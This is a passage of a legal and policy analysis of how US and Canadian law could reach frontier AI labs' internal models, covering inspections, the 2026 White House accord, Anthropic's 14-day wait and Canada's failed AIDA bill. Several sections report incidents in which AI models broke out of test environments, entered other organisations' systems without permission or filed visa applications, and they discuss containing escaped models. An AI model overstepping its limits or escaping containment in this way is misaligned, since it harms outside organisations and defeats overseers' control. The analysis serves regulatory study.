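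A lab would point out that frontier AI is not on that list and has hardly any history of regulation. The government's best answer comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines. The Court rejected the idea that only old industries can qualify for such inspections, because new and dangerous ones, such as nuclear power, then never could. In *Patel*, the Court also stressed that the four industries posed a clear and significant risk to the public. After the incidents of 2026, the government could more easily argue that frontier labs pose such a risk than that hotels do.

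Congress could avoid the risk by letting a lab challenge a demand for records before a judge or an independent official. The law could still allow immediate action in an emergency. Inspectors could get warrants for routine visits under a neutral schedule.

The SAFE AI Act draft includes resident evaluators, who raise a harder problem because their access is continuous. A warrant for a single inspection doesn't obviously authorise someone to read the company's internal messages all year. Congress could make access a condition of a licence and define which rooms, systems and records it covers, as the rules for nuclear plants do. Hiring private evaluators wouldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

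None of this applies when a lab invites the evaluators in. Amodei wants a law that requires labs to give evaluators roughly the access employees have. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily, but it could also ask them to leave.

### Commitments that need no legal power

The federal government currently relies mostly on promises. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day review in which security agencies could get early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier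 Models* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

These arrangements let officials see some unreleased models, but mainly ones that a lab plans to launch.

#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less closely tied to release. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors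 that receives the reports.

The controls should operate "during training and deployment", so the accord covers models before release, at least while they are in training. Whether it covers a finished model that only staff use depends on whether "deployment" includes internal use. The broader reading seems more natural, because under the accord companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. That provision followed a series of incidents that began inside labs. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

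The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

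Nobody can enforce the accord itself. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. If a company falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could sue it for deception, and investors might sue as well. A company that missed the deadline and admitted it would probably face only embarrassment. Lab B and Lab C did not sign the accord.

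The administration's AI task force took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want good relations with the White House have reason to comply, but the government could punish a company that refused only if it found a statute that the company had broken.

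#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's commitment of November 2026 is narrower than the accord but deals directly with automated AI research. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes later models more capable. The wait applies whether or not Anthropic has released the model, and as written it does not restrict other internal work. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company gives up two weeks of the new model's advantage.

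Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for any model with "significantly greater capabilities", and to let an agency extend it. The word "significantly" could create the same loophole as in the state laws, because a lab could call each small improvement minor.

Lifland's group modelled the effects of the wait, generously assuming that it applies to every small improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if a company kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which drew more press attention (including Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the group's modelling,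 that delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because the company's other research continues.

At present, only Anthropic can enforce the 14-day wait. Its embedded evaluators might notice a breach, but they would have no power to stop it. The company could make the promise enforceable in California by writing it into its SB 53 framework.

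## Canada's trade and commerce power and the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's Parliament would find it harder than Congress would to regulate a lab that sells nothing. In *Wickard* and *Raich*, the US Supreme Court let Congress regulate crops that people grew for themselves, because home growing as a whole affected a national market. Canadian courts have never adopted such a general rule, and an industry can matter a great deal to Canada's economy while remaining mainly a provincial responsibility.

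In 2022, Canada's federal government tried to regulate AI under its trade and commerce power through the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill tied most of its duties to trade across provincial or national borders. It never became law, but it is a useful example of a national government trying to use a narrow commerce power to cover AI development inside companies.

### Two branches of one power

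After a fire destroyed William Parsons's hardware store in Orangeville, Ontario, his insurer refused to pay because of a condition in his policy. An Ontario law set standard conditions for fire insurance and required insurers to print any variations conspicuously. Parsons's insurer had not done this, but it argued that the law was invalid because insurance was a trade and only Parliament could regulate trade.

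In *Citizens Insurance v. Parsons* (1881), the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, divided the trade and commerce power into two branches. One covers interprovincial and international trade, and the other covers "general regulation of trade affecting the whole dominion". Neither lets Parliament regulate the contracts of a particular business or trade. The Supreme Court of Canada still treated *Parsons* as a leading statement of the power in *Reference re Securities Act* (2011).

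The interprovincial branch lets Parliament control goods and services that cross a border, but gives it much less power over what happens before they do. In *The King v. Eastern Terminal Elevator* (1925), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down federal rules for grain elevators even though most of the grain was bound for export. The Manitoba Court of Appeal read the power more broadly in *R. v. Klassen* (1959). It let Parliament apply its wheat quotas to a feed mill that did business only within the province, because exempting such mills would have undermined the national system for marketing grain. *Klassen* is Canada's nearest equivalent to *Wickard*, but the courts have not turned it into a substantial effects test.

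Parliament could use the interprovincial and international branch of its trade and commerce power to set conditions on the models that Lab A sells across borders. It would have more trouble using that branch to regulate Lab B, which doesn't sell its models. For Lab B, Parliament might instead rely on the general branch, which can cover activity inside a single province if the law deals with a truly national matter.

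### The five criteria

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its test for the general branch in *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989). City National complained that General Motors had supported low-interest car loans for City National's competitors, according to Quimbee's *General Motors of Canada Ltd. v. City National Leasing*. City National sued under a federal competition statute that let victims of price discrimination claim damages. General Motors argued that only a province could create such a right to sue.

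A court deciding this kind of dispute begins with the law's "pith and substance", meaning its main purpose and effect, as the Library of Parliament (2018) explains. It then asks five questions:

1. *Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme?* The competition statute defined the forbidden practices, provided for investigations and set penalties. The right to sue was one part of that scheme.
2. *Does a regulatory agency oversee the scheme?* Public officials investigated breaches of the competition statute. In *MacDonald v. Vapor Canada* (1977), by contrast, the Court struck down a federal ban on dishonest business practices that relied on private lawsuits for its enforcement.
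3. *Does the law concern trade as a whole, and not a particular industry?* The Court upheld federal trademark law in 2005, in a dispute between the makers of Lego and a rival, because businesses of every kind use trademarks.
4. *Would the provinces be constitutionally unable to pass such a law, alone or together?* Each province can regulate business within its borders, but none can police a cartel across the whole country.
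5. *Would leaving out a province jeopardise the scheme elsewhere?* If one province tolerated price-fixing, companies there could distort prices throughout Canada.

The competition statute met all five criteria, so City National could sue, but a law doesn't have to meet every one. Chief Justice Dickson called the criteria a "preliminary checklist", according to *General Regulation of Trade Affecting the Whole Dominion*, and said that none need be decisive. The overriding question is whether the law addresses a genuinely national economic concern.

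Showing that a federal law would work better than ten provincial ones also does not establish that Parliament has the power to pass it. In its 2011 opinion, the Supreme Court of Canada warned against confusing the best policy with what the Constitution permits, so the claim that labs would prefer a single set of rules is not a constitutional argument.

### Beer, securities and spam

#### A rule about how one industry makes its product

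Labatt sold a beer called "Special Lite" with about 4% alcohol, but federal regulations limited light beer to 2.5%. In *Labatt Breweries v. Attorney General of Canada* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Parliament could not set such standards for beer under its trade and commerce power. The regulations controlled how a single industry made its product, not the movement of beer across borders, and applying them to every brewer in Canada didn't make them a regulation of trade as a whole.

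*Labatt* is the main obstacle to a federal rule on internal AI models. A requirement to test a model before staff use it, or to limit how much of the lab's research the model does, also controls how one industry makes its product. The U.S. Congress could probably impose such a requirement, because the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the distinction between production and commerce in the 1930s.

#### The national securities regulator

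Canada's provinces regulate the sale of shares and other securities. In 2010, the federal government drafted a law to create a single national regulator and asked the Supreme Court of Canada for an advisory opinion, called a reference, on whether Parliament could pass it. All nine judges concluded that Parliament could not.

The draft created a general scheme with a regulator, so the dispute was over the other three criteria. The government argued that the securities market had changed from a mainly local business into a national one. The Supreme Court of Canada wanted evidence of that change, "not mere conjecture". It noted that the draft largely copied existing provincial laws, which made it harder to believe that the market had outgrown them. The judges saw no necessary link between national capital markets and rules for registering a securities dealer in Saskatchewan or Quebec.

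But the Court accepted part of the government's case. It agreed that protecting the country's financial stability concerns trade as a whole. It said the provinces might not be able to manage systemic risk, where one company's default stops others from meeting their obligations and the damage spreads through the financial system. They also might not be able to collect data nationally so that officials could spot such risks early.

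The provinces had replied that they could do all this together by passing matching laws and handing their powers to a shared regulator. The Court agreed that they could, but pointed out that no legislature can bind its successors. Any province could later withdraw, so the provinces could not guarantee a lasting national defence against systemic risk.

#### The narrower securities law

The federal government then drafted a much narrower law as part of a joint plan with five provinces and Yukon. Provincial statutes would cover the everyday business of dealers and investors, and the federal law systemic risk and financial crime. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018) found that Parliament could pass the federal part. The court's summary, *Case in Brief*, says the draft "was written very carefully".

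The draft defined systemic risk as a threat to the stability of Canada's financial system that was connected to capital markets and could have a material adverse effect on the Canadian economy. Most of the regulator's powers depended on that definition. It could designate a financial product as "systemically important" only if the product could pose a systemic risk, and only after considering any existing provincial rules. It could then impose requirements on the product, but only to address that risk. It could also act urgently against a "serious and immediate" systemic risk.

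The regulator could demand records only to monitor capital markets, to detect or reduce systemic risk, or to analyse policy related to its mandate. It did not have to prove that a company was dangerous before demanding them. This matters for AI because officials may need a lab's records to find out whether its internal model is dangerous.

#### The anti-spam law

Canada's anti-spam law generally requires businesses to get recipients' consent before sending them commercial electronic messages. The federal telecommunications regulator fined CompuFinder, a Quebec company that sold training courses, $200,000 for breaking the law. CompuFinder argued that Parliament had exceeded its powers, as it had in the 2011 securities draft, because the law applied even to messages that stayed within one province.

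The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2020 as a valid use of the general trade and commerce power, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. Parliament can therefore regulate a particular technology throughout the economy, including some purely local uses of it. Scassa (2023) mentions the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Regulating AI in Canada* among the constitutional disputes over digital technology.

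The comparison with the anti-spam law gives more support to a law on how businesses use AI than to a law on frontier labs. The anti-spam law does not single out an industry, because companies in every industry send commercial emails. Only a few organisations train frontier models, so a law on their training and internal research would be more like the beer standards, which applied to a single industry.

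### What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define that term in regulations. The organisation responsible for such a system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, and keep records. The minister could have ordered it to stop using the system in some circumstances.

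One purpose stated in clause 4 was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems" through common requirements for their design, development and use. The other was to prohibit conduct that might result in serious harm to individuals or their interests.

Clause 5 used the trade purpose to limit who owed the duties. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out the original text alongside the later changes. The bill defined a "regulated activity" to include designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operations, but only if someone did so "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

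The bill covered the design and development of AI systems as well as their release, so it could have applied to a model that was never sold. Protecting consumers alone would not have required such broad coverage.

#### Scassa's reading

Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, compares AIDA with Canada's existing privacy law for businesses. That law applies when an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity, so one can usually ask whether a particular exchange was commercial. AIDA, however, covered work done inside a company long before any exchange with a customer.

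Scassa concludes that coverage depended on the organisation and its business. If an organisation operated for profit and had Canadian customers outside the province or country where it had its headquarters, AIDA would presumably have applied to its AI activities in Canada. A foreign company would have had to comply once its high-impact products reached Canadian customers, even if it had designed them long before.

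This reading explains why the bill covered design, but it also makes coverage depend on facts that may have little to do with the model. Two labs could train identical models for the same internal work, and the one with a customer in another province would have duties that the other did not.

A company could argue for a narrower reading. In the definition, the words about trade described the *activity*, so a court might ask whether the company developed this particular model in the course of interprovincial trade. That reading might exempt a model that a lab kept wholly separate from its products.

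#### Whether the offences escaped the trade limit

The second purpose in clause 4, about serious harm, does not mention trade. This omission suggests that the government was also relying on Parliament's separate criminal law power. Scassa argues that this reliance was circular, because the offences punished failures to meet duties that arose only from a regulated activity, and every regulated activity had to take place in the course of interprovincial or international trade.

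That is true of the offences that enforced the bill's regulatory duties, but the second part of the bill also contained general offences that did not use the definition of a regulated activity. One made it a crime to possess or use personal information to develop an AI system, knowing or believing that someone had obtained the information through an offence. Lab B could have committed that crime by training on stolen medical records, even if it never sold anything. Another offence covered systems that caused serious harm, but it applied only to a person who made the system available for use.

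### How the amendments moved coverage towards release

In November 2023, the minister responsible for the bill sent the House of Commons industry committee a long list of amendments. They would have deleted the definition of a regulated activity (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). A new section 5.1 would have applied the rules to AI systems and machine learning models "made available" in the course of international or interprovincial trade, and to managing the operations of systems used in that trade. The new section left out design and development, which the old definition had included.

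The department's guide to the amendments said that a developer should take care throughout a system's life but would not have to show compliance before putting the system on the market, "such as during research and development". The guide gave clarity and consistency with the European Union's AI Act as reasons for the change, and did not say that the Constitution required it.

The change would still have made the bill easier to defend in court. The original version regulated how companies designed their systems, largely on the ground that the companies did business across borders. Labatt also did business across borders, but the Supreme Court still struck down the federal standards for its beer. A rule that applies when a system is put on an interprovincial market fits much better within the interprovincial branch of the trade and commerce power.

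#### Frontier models gained a category of their own

In another respect, the amendments widened the bill by creating a category of "general-purpose" systems, designed for use in many fields, which would have included frontier models. Before first making such a system available, its developer would have had to assess the harms that foreseeable uses might cause, then establish and test measures to reduce them. An outside assessor would have had to check the developer's compliance.

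The high-impact category would have been less useful for regulating internal models. The amendments listed seven areas of use, including employment, health care, policing and decisions about access to services. AI research was not among them, although the government could have added others by regulation. Lab A's internal model could have been high-impact if the lab used it to choose which job applicants to interview, but not solely because the lab used it to design the next model.

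#### When using one model is research on another

The pre-release duties would not have applied to a model that Lab A kept to itself, but the duties on the operator of a general-purpose system might have. The operator would have had to assess and reduce risks, arrange human oversight, and make up for any pre-release steps that it had reason to believe nobody had taken, which could have meant all of them for a model that had never been released. A lab might therefore have owed much the same duties for using its model internally as for releasing it.

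The lab would have answered that its internal work was research and development, which the department said should not require proof of compliance. A lab that automates AI research is both using a finished model and developing the next one. The amendments did not say which description should prevail, and the lab would have had a strong interest in calling the work research and development.

The amendments would at least have strengthened the AI and Data Commissioner, a post already in the original bill, by transferring the minister's investigative powers to the commissioner and expanding them. The commissioner could have found out whether a system came under the law, ordered audits and entered premises. Those powers might have helped regulators find models they didn't know about, though the commissioner would still have needed some reason to suspect that a particular lab had one.

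Parliament never voted on the final text. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, as KYE Protocol's *AIDA* records.

### How the bill would have treated the three labs

On Scassa's reading, the original bill would have covered Lab A because it is a for-profit company with customers in other provinces. Even on the narrower reading, Lab A would have had a weak case that the bill didn't apply, because its internal model writes code for products it sells across borders. Under the amendments, coverage would have depended on whether its internal work counted as use or as research and development.

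The original bill might have required little of Lab A even if it had applied. Lab A would have had to assess whether its model was high-impact and keep records of its reasons. It would have had to reduce and monitor risks only if the government's regulations defined a high-impact system broadly enough to include a model used for AI research.

Under Scassa's test, Lab B would have escaped both versions of the bill because it has no customers. The government could have pointed to the lab's foreign chips and out-of-province investors, but neither involves trade "in artificial intelligence systems", the phrase used in clause 4. If the lab later began selling a model, the original bill would have started to cover its continuing development work, but by then the lab might have used several generations of unreleased models.

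Lab C would have fallen outside the Act for similar reasons. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the lawyer David Fraser told the committee that Parliament has "very little jurisdiction" over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto. He said the same was true of most small companies that adopt an AI system within one province, and predicted significant gaps in federal coverage. His point is less persuasive for a university that licenses its models to foreign companies, which Lab C does not do.

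#### If the internal model escapes

Suppose an Ontario lab's internal model breaks into a Quebec company's computers. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual, so damage to the company's computers would not have counted as harm. The lab would have had to consider whether individuals had also been harmed, for example because the model had exposed customers' bank details.

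The original bill would have required an organisation to notify the minister if a high-impact system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Under the amendments, the operator of a general-purpose system would have had to investigate if it had reason to suspect that its safeguards could not prevent serious harm. If the safeguards were inadequate, the operator would have had to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until it had better ones. An escape would be good evidence that the safeguards had failed. Lab A might therefore have had to stop using its model even if nobody had yet been hurt, but Lab B would not have had these duties.

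### Whether Parliament could have covered Lab B

AIDA's wording excluded Lab B, but wording that covered it might not have been constitutionally valid. The phrase "international and interprovincial trade" follows the interprovincial branch of *Parsons*, although Scassa describes the bill as an exercise of the general trade power. Competition law and the anti-spam law rest on the general branch and apply to many purely local dealings. If an AI law also qualified under that branch, Parliament could drop the cross-border business requirement and cover a lab with no customers.

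Such a law could easily meet the criteria that it create a general scheme and that a regulator oversee it. Scassa criticises AIDA for giving oversight to the minister who also promotes the AI industry. That is a serious policy objection, but the constitutional test seems to require public oversight, not full independence.

#### The objection that AI rules regulate one industry

Whether the law concerns trade as a whole is a harder question. Scassa observes that AI is used in every sector of the economy, and a general AI law could rely on that, as the anti-spam law relied on the general use of email. But a law detailed enough to govern how banks, hospitals and shops each use AI would start to resemble the 2011 draft securities law, which failed partly because it covered the daily business of people the provinces already regulated.

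A law confined to frontier labs avoids that problem but faces an objection under *Labatt*, because it would apply to a handful of companies that make the same kind of product. The government would reply that an industry's size matters less than the danger Parliament is addressing. The Court accepted that Parliament could protect the whole economy from certain things securities dealers might do, even though they also form an industry. An AI agent that breaks into networks might shut down other companies, which a brewer's weak beer cannot do.

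That reply works best for a rule about preventing escapes. It is much weaker for a rule about which employees may use an internal model, or whether the lab may run customers' messages through it, because those rules concern employment and privacy inside a business, which the provinces ordinarily regulate.

#### What the provinces cannot do

Each province can regulate the labs within its borders, but, as with systemic financial risk, a national system is hard to keep in place when any province can leave it. A province that wanted to attract AI investment might repeal its containment rules, and labs could move there while still exposing people elsewhere to the same danger. This is a good argument under both the fourth and fifth criteria.

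The argument needs evidence, because the 2011 opinion shows that judges won't simply accept the government's description of a changed industry. The 2026 incidents, in which models got into other organisations' systems, would help. It would be harder to prove that automated AI research inside a Canadian lab endangers the national economy, and the companies hold the best evidence on how quickly such research is accelerating.

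#### AI risk and systemic financial risk

A drafter could follow the 2018 securities law closely and begin with a definition like this invented one:

*Systemic AI risk means a threat to services on which Canada's economy depends that arises from the development or use of a frontier model and could have a material adverse effect on that economy.*

A regulator could then designate a particular model as systemically important, after considering any provincial rules. It could require the lab to contain that model and, in an emergency, order the lab to stop using it. Lab B's lack of customers would not matter, because the definition depends on what the model could do to the economy.

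The analogy works well for some dangers. If an internal model disabled a large cloud provider, businesses that depended on it might be unable to pay their suppliers, who would then be in financial trouble too. This resembles the "domino effect" the Court described in 2011. Theft of a model's weights could also qualify if the thief was likely to use the model for such attacks.

Other dangers fit the trade and commerce power less well. Officials can trace in advance the debts and contracts through which financial trouble spreads, but nobody can list the computers that an escaped model might attack. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten lives more than trade, and a court might doubt that a law against it was really about the economy. Faster AI research is not an economic threat in itself, so the government would have to argue that it leads to models that are harder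 to control, which might then escape and cause widespread damage. A court could find that argument too speculative without good evidence for each step.

Systemic risk is also hard to separate from daily business in practice. *A National Systemic Risk Clearinghouse?*, an analysis of the 2011 opinion, argues that nobody can manage systemic risk at a distance from the daily operations of securities markets, because many small local risks combine to create it. Whether an AI lab's internal model threatens the wider economy may likewise depend on an ordinary engineering decision, such as giving an agent a password. A regulator that follows every such decision is doing the kind of detailed supervision that the Court left to the provinces.

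#### A law that only collects information

The same analysis suggests a more modest federal role based on gathering information. Parliament might require every lab above a computing threshold to report its frontier models (including unreleased ones), the systems those models can reach, and any escapes. The provinces would still supervise the labs, while a federal office would look for dangers that cross provincial borders.

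A reporting law is probably the safest way to use the trade and commerce power for internal models. The Court spoke favourably of national data collection in 2011, and in 2018 it accepted broad powers to demand records as long as their purpose was to manage systemic risk. A reporting law would reach Lab A without much difficulty. It would probably reach Lab B too, because its purpose would be to protect the national economy, which a lab can endanger without selling anything.

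Lab C could still object that it takes no part in trade, whereas the companies in the securities cases were in the business of raising or investing money. The government would answer that an escaped university model could disrupt trade as badly as a company's, but no Canadian court has decided whether the power extends to an organisation whose only connection with trade is the harm it might cause.

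## Other Canadian powers that could cover internal use

Parliament's trade and commerce power is an uncertain basis for regulating a lab that sells nothing, especially if the lab is a university. Two other federal powers don't depend on trade. Parliament can make dangerous conduct a crime, and it can regulate a matter of national concern that the provinces can't handle themselves. Either power could apply to Lab C as easily as to Lab A, but courts have limited both in ways that would affect what an AI law could require.

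### The criminal law power

Section 91(27) of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives Parliament exclusive power over criminal law. In *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada restated that a valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose. That purpose must be to respond to a threat to a public interest such as peace, order, security, health or morality.

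Parliament can easily write a prohibition and a penalty, so most disputes over the criminal law power are about purpose. In the *Margarine Reference* (1949), the Court held that Parliament could not use this power to ban margarine, because the real aim was to protect the dairy industry from competition.

The conduct doesn't have to involve a sale. In *R. v. Malmo-Levine* (2003), the Court upheld the ban on possessing marijuana because Parliament reasonably feared that the drug was harmful. The Canadian government didn't have to connect possession to a market, whereas two years later, in *Raich*, the US government had to connect six home-grown plants to an interstate one.

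#### Toxic chemicals

*R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997) concerned a power company owned by the province of Quebec. Prosecutors accused it of releasing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, into a river. The federal environmental statute let ministers assess substances, list the toxic ones and restrict them. The limit on PCB releases, one gram a day, came from an interim order rather than from the statute itself.

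The company argued that this was environmental regulation, not criminal law. The Court upheld the scheme 5–4. The majority held that protecting the environment was a proper criminal law purpose, and that the statute was narrow enough because officials could restrict a substance only after finding it toxic. The dissenters objected that no crime existed until officials wrote the rules.

The decision matters for AI because Parliament could not list every dangerous use of a frontier model in advance. A statute could instead define the danger and let a minister add particular uses after an assessment.

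#### Embryo research

The *Assisted Human Reproduction Reference* (2010) went worse for the federal government. Quebec challenged rules that let doctors and scientists work with human sperm, eggs and embryos only as federal licences and regulations allowed. It did not challenge Parliament's bans on human cloning and payments to surrogate mothers.

The other judges split four to four, so Justice Cromwell decided the outcome. He held that most of the challenged rules were invalid because they regulated nearly every aspect of research and medical practice in the field. He upheld a few narrower rules, including those on donors' consent and on taking sperm or eggs from children.

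#### Genetic tests and evidence of harm

In 2017, Parliament made it a crime to require people to take a genetic test, or to disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service. Parliament was responding partly to fears that insurers and employers would use the results against people. The Attorney General of Canada argued against the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it 5–4.

The five judges in the majority disagreed on their reasons. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for three of them, required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", with no minimum level of seriousness. Justices Moldaver and Côté relied on what they considered ample evidence that people were avoiding useful tests out of fear, with grave effects on their health. The four dissenters wanted a precise threat and a factual basis for it, and found neither. They added that neither the novelty of genetic testing nor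 gaps in provincial legislation justified a criminal law.

Only three judges therefore clearly support the lower standard. *Erring in Law and in Fact*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, argues that the majority misapplied the standard and that the evidence of genetic discrimination was limited.

### Whether a ban on unsupervised AI research would pass

Suppose Parliament enacted this invented offence:

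*No one shall use a frontier model to design or train another frontier model without human approval of each training run, except under a licence.*

The sentence contains a prohibition, and Parliament could add a fine or prison term. The prohibition would apply to all three labs because it doesn't mention customers, revenue or trade.

The purpose would be to protect public safety from models that people can't control. Automated AI research does not itself injure anyone, but that does not disqualify the purpose. The Asper Centre's *Supreme Court Upholds Federal Powers to Combat Genetic Discrimination* explains that in 2020 Justice Karakatsanis accepted that Parliament may target the precursors of a harm. Forcing someone to disclose a genetic test comes before discrimination, much as unsupervised research might come before a loss of control.

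Anthropic's faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face would both support the government's case, but METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models low. The attack also began during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that automated research caused the loss of control.

This would probably be enough for a reasoned apprehension of harm. Under the dissenters' approach, the government would have to explain how unsupervised research leads to a dangerous model and why human approval of training runs would help. Parliament could improve its chances by holding hearings and obtaining the labs' records before legislating. Those records might also show that the ban should cover some other activity.

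#### The licensed exceptions

A licensing requirement doesn't automatically turn a criminal law into ordinary regulation. In the *Firearms Reference* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that required gun owners to hold licences and register their guns. Guns are dangerous, and the licences served public safety. An owner needed a licence even if he never sold a gun or took it out of the province.

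The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (2009) regulates work that is more like AI research. It prohibits laboratories from possessing, producing or using listed pathogens and toxins without a federal licence, and it covers universities as well as companies. The Supreme Court has not ruled on its validity. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens and argues that developers should work on risky models only in the most secure facilities.

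The greater risk is that the licensing rules would grow until they resembled the invalid rules on embryo research. Parliament could fairly require a licensed lab to isolate its research agents and be able to stop them. If the licence also controlled hiring, research budgets and ordinary experiments, a court might conclude that Parliament was regulating AI research as a field. A court would probably uphold a narrow offence, but that would leave much of a lab's internal work unsupervised.

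#### The argument that criminal law is a precarious basis

In 2023, researchers Isaac Gazendam and Alex Macfarlane of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute criticised the government for basing its failed 2022 AI bill partly on criminal law. *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’* (Macnab, 2023) reports that Gazendam doubted the criminal law power could support a bill that left so much to regulations and official discretion. He expected a challenge on that ground sooner than one based on trade.

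The criticism is strong for a bill that leaves its central term, "high-impact", undefined, and weaker for the invented offence, because the statute itself describes the forbidden conduct. But labs may soon automate research in ways the offence doesn't cover, and Parliament would then have to amend it or give officials the discretion that worried Gazendam. *Hydro-Québec* allows some discretion, though it was decided by only one vote.

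Gazendam and Macfarlane preferred the general branch of the trade and commerce power or the national concern branch of "peace, order and good government". Macfarlane thought national concern would give Parliament flexibility as AI changed.

#### When the model has already escaped

Existing criminal law covers some escapes, but usually not the lab's failure to prevent them. Canadian law makes it a crime to use someone else's computer fraudulently and without authorisation. If an Ontario lab's model broke into a Quebec company's network, prosecutors would have trouble proving that offence against staff who neither intended the break-in nor knew about it. Criminal negligence doesn't require intent, but the offences based on it require death or bodily harm.

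A new offence could punish a lab for running an agent capable of such attacks without adequate containment, even if the agent never escaped. This would address the incidents of 2026 more directly than a ban on automated research would, and prosecutors would have better evidence of the danger.

### The national concern branch

Parliament could use a national concern law to set up a regulator, license labs and require regular reports, without having to frame the law as a prohibition with a penalty. But the government would have to show that the subject is distinct enough to justify a permanent federal power over it.

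#### Wood waste, carbon and large projects

In *R. v. Crown Zellerbach* (1988), a logging company dredged wood waste from the sea floor off Vancouver Island and dumped it in deeper water nearby. The dumping took place inside British Columbia, and nobody showed that the waste had harmed navigation or marine life. The Supreme Court of Canada still upheld the federal permit requirement for dumping at sea, 4–3, because marine pollution was a matter of national concern.

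The Court asked whether the subject had a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that separated it from provincial matters. It also asked whether the loss of provincial power under federal control would be acceptable. The test for distinctiveness included "provincial inability", which concerns how one province's failure to act would affect people elsewhere.

In the 2021 carbon pricing reference, the Court made the test stricter but upheld the federal law 6–3. The federal government must first show, with evidence, that the matter concerns the country as a whole. The matter must also be specific and different in kind from what provinces regulate. To prove provincial inability, the government must show that the provinces can't deal with the matter under the Constitution, even jointly, that one province's refusal to take part would undermine the scheme elsewhere, and that the refusal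 would have grave consequences outside that province.

Carbon pricing met the test because the Court defined the subject narrowly, as minimum national standards for the price of greenhouse gas emissions. Provinces could design their own systems, and the federal price applied only where theirs were too weak.

In the *Impact Assessment Reference* (2023), the Court held, 5–2, that Parliament had exceeded its powers in a law on assessing major projects such as mines. It warned that the 2021 decision had not given Parliament power over greenhouse gas emissions in general. A ruling that upholds one narrow federal standard therefore doesn't let Parliament regulate everything related to the same danger.

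#### Whether catastrophic AI risk is distinct

In the US laws, "catastrophic risk from frontier models" covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. These dangers have different causes and call for different safeguards, so a court could see them as several subjects that happen to involve the same technology.

"Minimum national standards for containing frontier models and reporting escapes" would be easier to defend because it describes a particular task and would apply to few organisations. Containment also differs from the ordinary business uses of AI that provinces regulate, because a model with network access can cause damage in another province within minutes. A computing threshold would help show which models the law covered, though it is a weak measure of how dangerous each one is.

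The argument that provinces can't guarantee a lasting national system applies here too. Ontario could do little about a model that escaped from a poorly contained lab in Alberta. The federal government must show that provinces are unable to deal with the matter, not just unwilling, so it would not be enough that some provinces had not yet acted.

The grave consequences would be the hardest part to prove. In 2021, the Court could rely on established climate science. The AI incidents of 2026 crossed borders and showed that labs can lose control of agents, but they were far from catastrophic. The government would need expert evidence on what stronger models could do, and some of that evidence would be forecasts.

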